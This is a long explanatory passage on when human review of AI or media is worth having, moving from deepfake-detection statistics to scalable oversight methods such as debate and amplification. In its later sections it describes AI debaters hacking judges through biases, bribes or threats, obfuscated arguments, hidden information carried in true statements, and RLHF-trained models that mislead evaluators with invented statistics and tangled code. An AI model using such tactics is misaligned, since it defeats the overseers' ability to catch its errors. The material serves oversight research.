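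In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved a general version of this using the proof-checking language Lean. However much a person's opinion improves predictions, it has no value for a decision unless some opinion they might give would change which action is best.

### A weak judge and a strong one

If the editor catches 55% of fakes and wrongly flags 32% of genuine videos, their d′ is about 0.6, which is better than people managed on Cooke's imitation news feed but much worse than they did on portraits. If 5% of all the videos are fake (the *base rate*), then out of 1,000 videos the editor will on average flag 27.5 of the 50 fakes and 304 of the 950 genuine ones. A flagged video then has an 8.3% chance of being fake (27.5 out of 331.5), and a video that passes has a 3.4% chance (22.5 out of 668.5).

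The threshold falls between those two figures only if publishing a fake is about 11 to 29 times as bad as losing a genuine video. The table shows the total harm from each of three policies for the 1,000 videos, counting each lost genuine video as 1.

| Cost of publishing one fake | Publish everything | Reject everything | Follow the editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 950 | 529 |
| 19 | 950 | 950 | 732 |
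| 40 | 2,000 | 950 | 1,204 |

In the middle row, the editor reduces the site's losses by 23%, even though 11 out of 12 flagged videos are genuine. This saves about 0.22 per video, so the benefit disappears if the editor's time per video costs more than about a fifth of what the site loses when it rejects a genuine video. In the other rows, the site would do better to ignore the editor.

A much better judge might catch 93% of fakes and flag 3% of genuine items, as the frequent AI users in Russell's experiment did with articles from 2024. The last column below shows how many times worse publishing a fake must be than rejecting a genuine item for the check to matter.

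| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | Base rate | Chance of a fake after a flag | Chance of a fake after a pass | Range in which the check matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 32% | 5% | 8.3% | 3.4% | 11 to 29 |
| 55%, 32% | 50% | 63% | 40% | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| 93%, 3% | 5% | 62% | 0.4% | 0.6 to 263 |
| 93%, 3% | 50% | 97% | 6.7% | 0.03 to 14 |
| 93%, 3% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.007% | 32 to 13,800 |

The base rate determines where the range lies, and the judge's skill determines how wide it is. At any base rate, the top of the range is 2.6 times the bottom for the weak judge and about 430 times the bottom for the strong judge.

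This is why no single accuracy figure shows when a check stops being worth having. On an even mix of real and fake items, the weak judge is right 61.5% of the time and the strong judge 95%. The weak judge is still worth having when 5% of videos are fake and publishing a fake is 19 times as bad as rejecting a genuine video. But the strong judge is useless when one video in a thousand is fake and publishing a fake is 20 times as bad, because even a flagged video is 97% likely to be genuine and the site should publish it. Accuracy on the actual mix of items is no better a guide. When 5% of items are fake, someone who approves everything without looking is right 95% of the time, while the weak judge is right only 67% of the time.

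If we instead fix how bad each error is, the rule gives the range of base rates in which a check is useful. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the medical version, in which doctors treat without testing when the probability of disease is above one threshold, and neither test nor treat when it is below a lower one. For a site that considers publishing a fake 19 times as bad as losing a real video, the weak editor is useful only if between 3.0% and 7.4% of videos are fake.

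Participants in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* were told that at least one of five videos of Tom Cruise was a deepfake, and exactly one was. Of those who picked a single video, 39.3% picked the deepfake, about twice the 20% expected from guessing, but most still picked a genuine video. Taking down a video on the evidence of one such pick makes sense only if leaving up a fake is more than about 1.5 times as bad as removing a real video.

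Shah's team found that the value of a human check in medicine also depends on how bad each kind of error is. They combined an AI's assessments of 500 chest X-rays with the opinions of five radiologists, and looked at the tenth of cases in which a radiologist and the AI disagreed most. When a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value for the decision in 11% of those cases. With the same opinions but a false alarm five times as bad as a miss, this rose to 97%.

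### When fakes are rare

A low base rate also makes people miss more of what they are looking for. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Professionals have the same problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

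When targets are rare, people seem to keep their skill at detecting them but become more inclined to answer "nothing there". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in response bias in that direction, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

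Suppose the weak editor's cut-off moves by 0.5 in that direction. The editor's d′ stays the same, but they now catch only 35% of fakes and flag 17% of genuine videos. A flag now raises the probability of a fake to 10%, which is more than it did before the shift, while a pass lowers it only to 3.9%, which is less reassuring than before. That suits a site that mainly worries about losing good videos. But a site that considers a fake 27 times as bad as a lost video could rely on the editor before the shift and should reject every video after it.

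People who look for AI fakes are less certain to shift in this direction. The effect was larger when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues note that in some sorting tasks without such feedback, people instead widened the rare category to include more items. A moderator who seldom finds out which posts were fake could shift in either direction.

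### Paying people to stay alert

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to people's minds wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Paying people to be more attentive gets more expensive as AI improves, a problem that the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox (Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

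Suppose an AI drafts reports and a company pays a reviewer for each report that turns out to be correct. Checking a report carefully takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer and catches 80% of errors. If the AI gets 10% of reports wrong, checking raises the chance that a report is correct by 8 percentage points, so a self-interested reviewer will check carefully only if the company pays at least $12.50 per correct report. The minimum payment rises to $125 when the AI's error rate falls to 1%, and to $1,250 when it falls to 0.1%.

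The company has to pay this for almost every report, since nearly all are correct anyway. At an error rate of 1%, review is worth paying for only if an uncaught error costs more than about $15,600. If the company could observe the reviewer's effort and pay $1 for it directly, review would be worth paying for if an uncaught error cost more than $125.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proved that under any rule that pays only for correct final answers, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Real reviewers are often more conscientious than the ones in the model, but few people can stay conscientious through a thousand correct reports in a row. According to the Wharton summary, companies may rationally respond by delaying use of the AI, accepting its occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable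 AI that keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the company puts a known error into 5% of reports and pays $25 for each one the reviewer finds, careful checking earns $1 per report on average, however good the AI is. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to find only the planted ones. Planting also makes errors more common, which should reduce misses, but results from search tasks are mixed. Of the remedies Wolfe's team tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

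### Forgers who try again and judges who agree

The weak editor lets a fake through 45% of the time. If the editor judges each fake independently, a forger who submits five different fakes has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.55⁵). The strong judge lets only 7% through, which reduces the forger's chance to 30%, but with fifty attempts it rises to 97%. A site can prevent repeated attempts by making them expensive, for example by closing an account after one rejected fake and charging for new accounts.

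It can also add judges. If 11 people each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, their majority vote is right about 75% of the time. Eleven independent editors like the weak one would together catch 63% of fakes and flag only 10% of genuine videos. If 5% of videos were fake, a video they flagged would have a 24% chance of being fake, and one they passed would have a 2.1% chance. Their verdict would therefore change the decision whenever letting a fake through was between about 3 and 46 times as bad as losing a genuine video.

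Majority voting makes detection worse on items that fool most people. If each of 11 judges has a 45% chance of recognizing a particularly good fake, the majority will recognize it only 37% of the time. A good average score can hide this, because the same panel may do very well on clumsy fakes.

Judges also share errors, which limits the benefit of pooling their judgments. Suppose 60% of videos are obvious to everybody and the other 40% fool everybody. Each judge is right 60% of the time, and so is a majority vote of 11 or 11,000 judges. Mixed results from pooling people's judgments of faces suggest that real groups fall between this case and one where judges err independently.

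A person who checks an AI's verdict may be relying on the same evidence as the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how much an AI's advice adds to what the person already knows. It also covers correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent.

### Deferring to the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. A reviewer who always accepts the AI's answer adds no information, so their approval doesn't change the probability of an error.

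*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of the difference arose because correct suggestions helped the readers. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

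Knowing about AI's faults doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases still scored 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice had no errors.

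Other studies found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and a wrong estimate for the AI's correct one in another 29. That 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the mammogram figures. The pathologists also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which gave them an answer of their own to defend. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate was 9.0% for members of the public and 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors' notes showed no detectable sign that the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments.

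Some of this variation probably comes from how hard the AI's output is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking an AI's reading of an emissions table let more errors through when they had to do the extra work of entering a correction each time they marked something wrong. People who liked AI also missed more errors than those who were wary of it.

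People can also defer to AI too little. In the fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgment, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about. A person who puts in less effort because the AI seems sure, and then overrules it on a hunch, adds little.

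### More items than anyone can read

Reviewers can also run out of time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review one item properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. A reviewer who has eight hours and needs ten minutes per item can review 48 items a day. If 240 arrive, the reviewer can give each one two minutes or leave four fifths unread.

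Reviewers make worse decisions when they are rushed. Naito cites research showing that patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that their patents were less likely to be valid. Examiners' workloads can also jump. In December 2025 Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps up with it for only 2.6 years. Fatigue from long queues also seems to reduce accuracy, which declined among people who judged more than about 30 news texts.

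People who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer on their own, often stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files. But approving fewer actions by hand doesn't always mean supervising less. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

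A reviewer with time for 48 items should check those where a verdict could change the decision. These are usually the items near the threshold, which aren't necessarily the ones the AI is least certain about or the reviewer knows most about. A few checks at important points can also replace many small ones. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had an AI system produce social science studies. Critical failures fell from 72% of studies to 16% when humans made the decisions about the research question, the method and publication, and fixed code did the calculations. Some of that drop came from the fixed code, though a smaller comparison suggested that the human decisions helped too.

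### Why keep a weak check

Even a poor reviewer stops some of the clumsiest fakes, such as the output of older generators. A weak check may also be better than what replaces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that when an agent asked people for permission, they approved 40% of the actions that went beyond its task. Yet among the experiment's first 94 participants, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than asking for permission did.

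Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. A named editor can explain a decision, hear a complaint and lose their job. But the editor may also take the blame for errors nobody could have caught at that speed. Naito cites Elish's term for someone in this position, a "moral crumple zone".

An organization that wants real accountability has to measure whether its reviewers actually check the AI's output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests tracking how many planted faults reviewers catch, how long they take, and how often they overrule the AI compared with how often it is wrong. If an AI errs in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer should overrule it about ten times in a thousand cases. A reviewer who never does is almost certainly approving outputs without checking them. The paper recommends regular practice without the AI, which would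 also help with a concern raised in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing an AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it.

The strongest reason to keep a weak check is deterrence, which the decision rule leaves out because it treats the share of fakes as fixed. When a fake was 10 times as bad as a lost video, the news site did slightly better by publishing everything, with a total harm of 500, than by following the weak editor, with 529. But if forgers hear that nobody is checking, they will send more fakes. Publishing everything becomes the worse policy once the share of fakes rises from 5% to 5.3%, so, leaving aside salary, the editor only has to deter a few forgers to be worth having.

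The editor can deter forgers only if the site rejects the videos the editor flags, even though each one, taken by itself, is worth publishing. The site's staff will often be tempted to make an exception, but once forgers learn that the site publishes flagged videos anyway, they have no reason to fear the editor.

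## What scalable oversight assumes about the human judge

When people rate an AI's answers during its training, their verdicts change the AI itself, whereas an editor's verdict on a video affects only that video. In a common method, raters compare two answers to the same request, a program called a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training adjusts the AI so that its answers score higher. Training therefore rewards whatever looks good to raters, so if they can't tell good work from bad, the AI learns to win their approval instead of learning to do good work.

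UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of raters who judge code by reading it and can't tell whether it will run. If raters prefer a neat-looking program that hides its errors to a cluttered one that handles them properly, training teaches the AI to hide errors. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways. Raters therefore can't assume, as they could with a human programmer, that an AI that got the hard part right also got the easy part right.

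*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what people can do. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still recognize a good result. In the hardest cases, they can neither do the task nor judge the result. Scalable oversight is for these cases, and its methods try to replace a judgment of quality that people can't make with smaller judgments that they can make.

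### What each method leaves to the person

In the simplest method, one AI answers a question, another critiques the answer, and a person reads both before rating the answer. The person no longer has to find the flaws but must still tell real flaws from invented ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find errors in summaries and code, but sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

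In their own experiments, the judge was a weaker AI, and critics helped in three of five pairings of models on programming and logic problems. In those three, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when the answering AI only defended its own answer. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarizing them, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

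Recursive reward modeling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a series of AIs to help people judge increasingly hard tasks. People first train an AI on a task they can judge alone, such as checking whether a cited paper supports a sentence. That AI then helps them judge a harder task, such as writing a literature review. Their ratings train a second AI, which helps them judge the next task. At every stage, people must be able to use the helpers' reports to tell good work from bad, and notice when a helper is wrong. If an early helper overlooks a certain kind of mistake, later AIs may learn to make it.

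In *amplification*, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed the same year, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI answer these, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly, and use copies of the improved AI to answer the parts of harder questions. The person must be able to tell which smaller questions would settle the large one and what their answers together imply, but never judges the final answer as a whole.

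In *debate*, two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning. The debates are needed only during training, and Irving and colleagues suggest that a program could learn to predict people's verdicts, so that people would judge only some of the debates. The human judge must be able to tell who is right about the last point in dispute, which should be much smaller than the original question. Debate has the most developed theory of the four methods, so its assumptions are the easiest to examine.

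### Checking a small part of a large answer

A novice can't tell whether a champion's move in the board game Go is good, but can see who won by counting the score at the end. Irving and colleagues hope that debate will let people judge answers in the same way, without following the analysis behind them.

Counting prime numbers shows how far this might go. Suppose one AI states how many primes there are below a trillion, and how many of them are below half a trillion. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opposing AI says which. The first AI then has to divide that half in the same way. After 40 rounds only one number is left. The judge has to do some subtraction and check whether that number is prime, instead of checking a trillion numbers.

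Irving's team proved that, with perfect play and enough rounds, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that the judge needs to read very little of the debate. If a circuit with *s* logic gates could work out the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

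The judge in these proofs is a program that never makes a mistake, and Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy. They worry, for instance, about how a human would judge a dispute over one step of a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. A judge who has never heard of "left adjoints" can still see that if all left adjoints are unique, and this object is a left adjoint, then it is unique. But Irving and colleagues don't know whether people can do this reliably, or whether a debater could fool them with a step that only looks logical. Other questions may not reduce to a single point, because the answer depends on weighing many pieces of weak evidence together.

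### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate also needs the honest side to be able to expose a false argument. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, one AI recommends a vacation in Bali, and the other only has to point out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The first can reply that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and the debate continues until one of them has no answer.

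Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes *obfuscated arguments*, which break this pattern. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest AI claims it is prime anyway, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims about the ranges is false. To find out which, the opponent would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being impractical. The opponent will almost certainly choose an empty range at some stage and lose the debate.

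In this example, the judge could also run the quick test. The danger is greater when no such test exists, as with a large program that probably contains a bug neither AI can find.

One remedy is to make the AI write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For software, that would mean explaining how and why every piece works. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates with this requirement in which arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected payoff, even for an AI with limited computing power. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

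In *prover-estimator debate*, the honest side can win without finding the flaw in the other side's argument. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one subclaim to debate further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. Only if the prover is right about the direction does it earn a reward, which is proportional to the estimator's error. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces the estimates.

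Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, one is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator answers that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to 1 point at most. The prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, and the estimator has already concluded that the original claim is false.

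Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can always do this with a limited amount of extra computing. In their proof, however, the bound on its work grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, so a real debate would probably have to divide claims into two or three parts at a time instead of ten. (The main theorem of an earlier version was wrong, and three researchers who are now among the authors found and fixed the mistake.)

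The estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many subclaims a little. An honest prover is sure to win only if small doubts about the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. If two thirds of studies support a drug, someone would have to discredit about a quarter of the supporting studies to reverse the majority. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is much more fragile. Even if each step is 99% likely to be right, the chain could contain a wrong step every time. When an honest prover has only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects its correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the safer mistake, because the protocol can't tell true fragile arguments from false ones.

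Debate depends on the judge recognizing a flaw when a debater points it out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which an AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out exactly what was wrong with its opponent's argument.

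### How imperfect checks add up

Judges make mistakes, but several imperfect checks can be better than one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out how much better in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Their setting resembles *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. The judge rejects the answer at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

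Let *q* be the highest chance that a false answer passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes. A false answer therefore passes one check with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q)

and passes *n* checks with a probability of at most the *n*th power of that. A true answer passes all *n* with a probability of at least (ac)ⁿ, where *a* is the lowest chance that the AI replies adequately.

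Zhang and colleagues apply this to multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). A wrong product passes a random test called Freivalds' check at most half the time. Their example assumes that a person carries out each test correctly about 99% of the time but multiplies the matrices correctly only 93.8% of the time. After five tests, the person has at most a 3.3% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 91% chance of accepting a right one. If they multiplied the matrices directly instead, their chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2%.

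After 20 tests, a wrong product has about a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted, but the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a right one falls to 69%.

Small checks are less useful when each covers little of the work. Zhang's other example is a conference schedule with a list of requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. Bringing the risk of missing it below 5% would take about 600 independent random checks, so the organizer would do better to check all 200 requirements.

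The formula also assumes that the person is equally reliable on every check, whatever happened on earlier ones. Suppose a correctly done check passes a false answer half the time, and people do 90% of checks correctly. The table shows the chance that a false answer passes every check, under two explanations of the other 10%. In the first, everyone occasionally does a check wrong, at random, and passes the answer. In the second, one person in ten has misunderstood the subject and passes everything.

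| Number of checks | Random slips | One person in ten passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 10.1% |
| 20 | Below 0.001% | 10.0% |

Repetition almost eliminates random slips, but it can't bring the risk of error below 10% when the cause is a misunderstanding. Asking a second person helps only if that person doesn't share the misunderstanding.

### Judges with the same blind spot

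Formal work on debate usually models the human judge as an oracle that answers any question in one step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses this model, with the aim of consulting the oracle as little as possible. Zhang and colleagues point out that such work treats the judge's answers as correct by definition.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, examines what happens if the human judge's errors are systematic rather than random. A protocol can average out random errors by sampling more, but it can avoid systematic ones only by asking different questions. The post's proposal is to assume that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, though we don't know which ones. The AI attacking a claim may then overrule the judge on up to that share of questions, so a claim survives only if it doesn't depend on any small set of answers.

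Debaters influence which questions the judge has to answer. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters might steer most debates into that 1%, because false claims can win there. The overruling rule could also be too strict. A commenter on the post points out that any one dispute may depend on a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and the attacker could overrule every question in that fraction. The commenter also asks how anyone could measure people's error rate on questions with no known answers. One reply is that teams of experts with more time could answer some of these questions more accurately.

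Researchers call exploiting a judge's biases in a debate *judge hacking*. Irving and colleagues already worried that people might believe whatever fits their existing opinions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds bribes and threats, which can work even if the AI can't follow through on them, as long as the judge believes them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge made their answers to math problems more accurate but also taught them to hack the judge. It cites another in which debate training reduced reward hacking, where an AI earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Debate may therefore improve on ordinary AI grading and still leave the judge open to exploitation.

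A jury could help if its members have different blind spots, and Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of AI judges. They gave some judges a false belief about the general topic, then had the panel discuss the debate. In panels of seven judges from the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges in mixed panels differed in both model and assigned persona, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

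Finding a diverse jury may be harder than it sounds, because seven people of different ages, countries and politics can all share the same wrong intuition about probability. Organizers can only find out whether they do by testing them on questions with known answers.

### When the verdict is right but the judge is misled

Suppose two AIs debate whether a bridge design is safe, and the judge correctly concludes that it is. Every statement in the debate is true, but the winning AI takes all its examples from bridges built by one company. The judge may form a high opinion of that company, though the debate was not about it.

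Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that an AI can use a debate to convey information about a second question that the judge isn't considering, because many different sets of true statements can win. They studied debates in which one AI estimates a probability for each step of a calculation, and its opponent can appeal to the judge if an estimate is too far off. The AI can shift its estimates slightly up or down and still win. These shifts can carry the information, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

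Holland and colleagues suggest that the opponent should also look for deviations that persist over several rounds. This limits the nudging but gives the judge more work. Their model measures how much information the debate contains, but doesn't test whether a person would notice it or change their mind. It shows that guaranteeing correct verdicts doesn't rule out this kind of influence, but not that the influence would be large.

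### When software checks the proof

In mathematics and some programming, people can leave nearly all the checking to software. An AI writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a proof assistant confirms that each step follows from the rules. A long proof then takes the person no more effort to check than a short one. Obfuscation can't hide a gap either, because the software rejects any proof with a missing step.

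The person still has to judge whether the formal statement captures what people meant, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the theorem that the software checks may not match the original informal claim. Suppose a company asks for a sorting program and a proof that it works, and the AI proves that each item in the output is at least as large as the one before it. The proof is valid, but a program that always returned an empty list would also meet that condition. Somebody has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

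Judging two lines is much easier than judging ten thousand, but it is still a quality judgment that the proof assistant can't make. If training rewards accepted proofs, an AI that writes both the statement and the proof may also have a reason to write a weak statement, because weak statements are easier to prove. For complex software, the statement can run to many pages. For much of what people ask of AI, such as advice on whether to change jobs, nobody knows how to state formally what would make an answer good.

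### What overseers can do that viewers can't

The people who supervise an AI can question it, and can put the same question to separate copies to see whether the answers agree. They can set rules, such as rejecting any answer that comes without evidence. They can run code the AI writes instead of just reading it. They can also train a second AI to attack the first one's work, which should help as long as the two don't gain by cooperating. Someone watching a suspicious video from an anonymous account can do none of this, although a platform can set rules about what people post.

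Running code is like lateral reading because both rely on evidence that the maker of the program or website can't easily control. Overseers should therefore expect more from tests and outside evidence than from a closer look at the AI's explanation.

Training puts much more pressure on an overseer's judgment than a forger usually puts on a viewer's. A forger might make 20 versions of a fake and post the best one. Training can compare many thousands of answers and shift the AI toward whichever kind raters approve of. If raters prefer a subtly flawed kind of answer to a sound one 55% of the time, they do only slightly worse than chance, but training can still make the flawed kind the AI's usual answer. This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone. An overseer's mistakes can also affect everyone who later uses the AI, while a viewer's mistake mainly affects what that viewer believes.

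Viewers also often have better access to the truth than overseers do. Irish voters fooled by the fake RTÉ bulletin could see Catherine Connolly's name on the ballot by Friday. An overseer who approves a subtly wrong answer to a new scientific question may have nowhere to look it up and may never learn of the mistake. Researchers can study such overseers by giving them questions that only experts can answer. But an overseer who does well on those may still fail on questions that experts can't answer either.

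## Experiments with people judging AI work beyond their expertise

Training an AI on people's ratings, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make its wrong answers harder for people to catch. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks and asked 45 people to judge the results.

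In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. None of the participants knew whether an output came from the model before or after its training.

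The training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often and made more mistakes in judging it. The hit rate here is the share of wrong answers that evaluators rejected, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Error rate, before and after | Hit rate, before and after |
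|---|---|---|
| Reading, from ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 59.0%, 34.9% |
| Reading, from general preferences between chatbots | 40.8%, 48.2% | 53.3%, 29.8% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 70.4%, 52.1% |

In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Greater leniency alone can't explain this, because the model was right about half the time, so someone who approved every answer would have been wrong only about half the time. The evaluators also hadn't stopped trying. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

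The trained reading model invented statistics that evaluators found convincing and argued consistently for its wrong answers, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In a pilot study for the programming task, people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen's team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write tangled programs that did well on simple tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its faults were easier to see.

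### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, and in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, never saw the story. A model trained this way can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing, because it can't learn to answer correctly.

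When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept Llama 3.1, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was probably not the only cause of the original result. They repeated only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

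Wen's team defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that real raters often lack the time to check a long text, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates this. The point about raters is fair, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. The reading experiment is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, though a better one to what could happen if developers asked an AI questions beyond its ability and rewarded the most plausible answer.

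The programming result is less doubtful. The code cut off about a third of the problems, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect. They also accept the general risk, noting that training on user feedback has already led products to mislead people.

Nobody seems to have repeated the human evaluation with a later model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating after training on feedback, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common. That fits Wen's conclusion but isn't a replication, because it measures the model's language, not how often evaluators are wrong. Training can also make work easier to check. In a 2024 experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, Kirchner and others trained a model to write solutions that a weaker AI could verify, and people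 working under time limits also found the solutions easier to check.

### Debates about a hidden text

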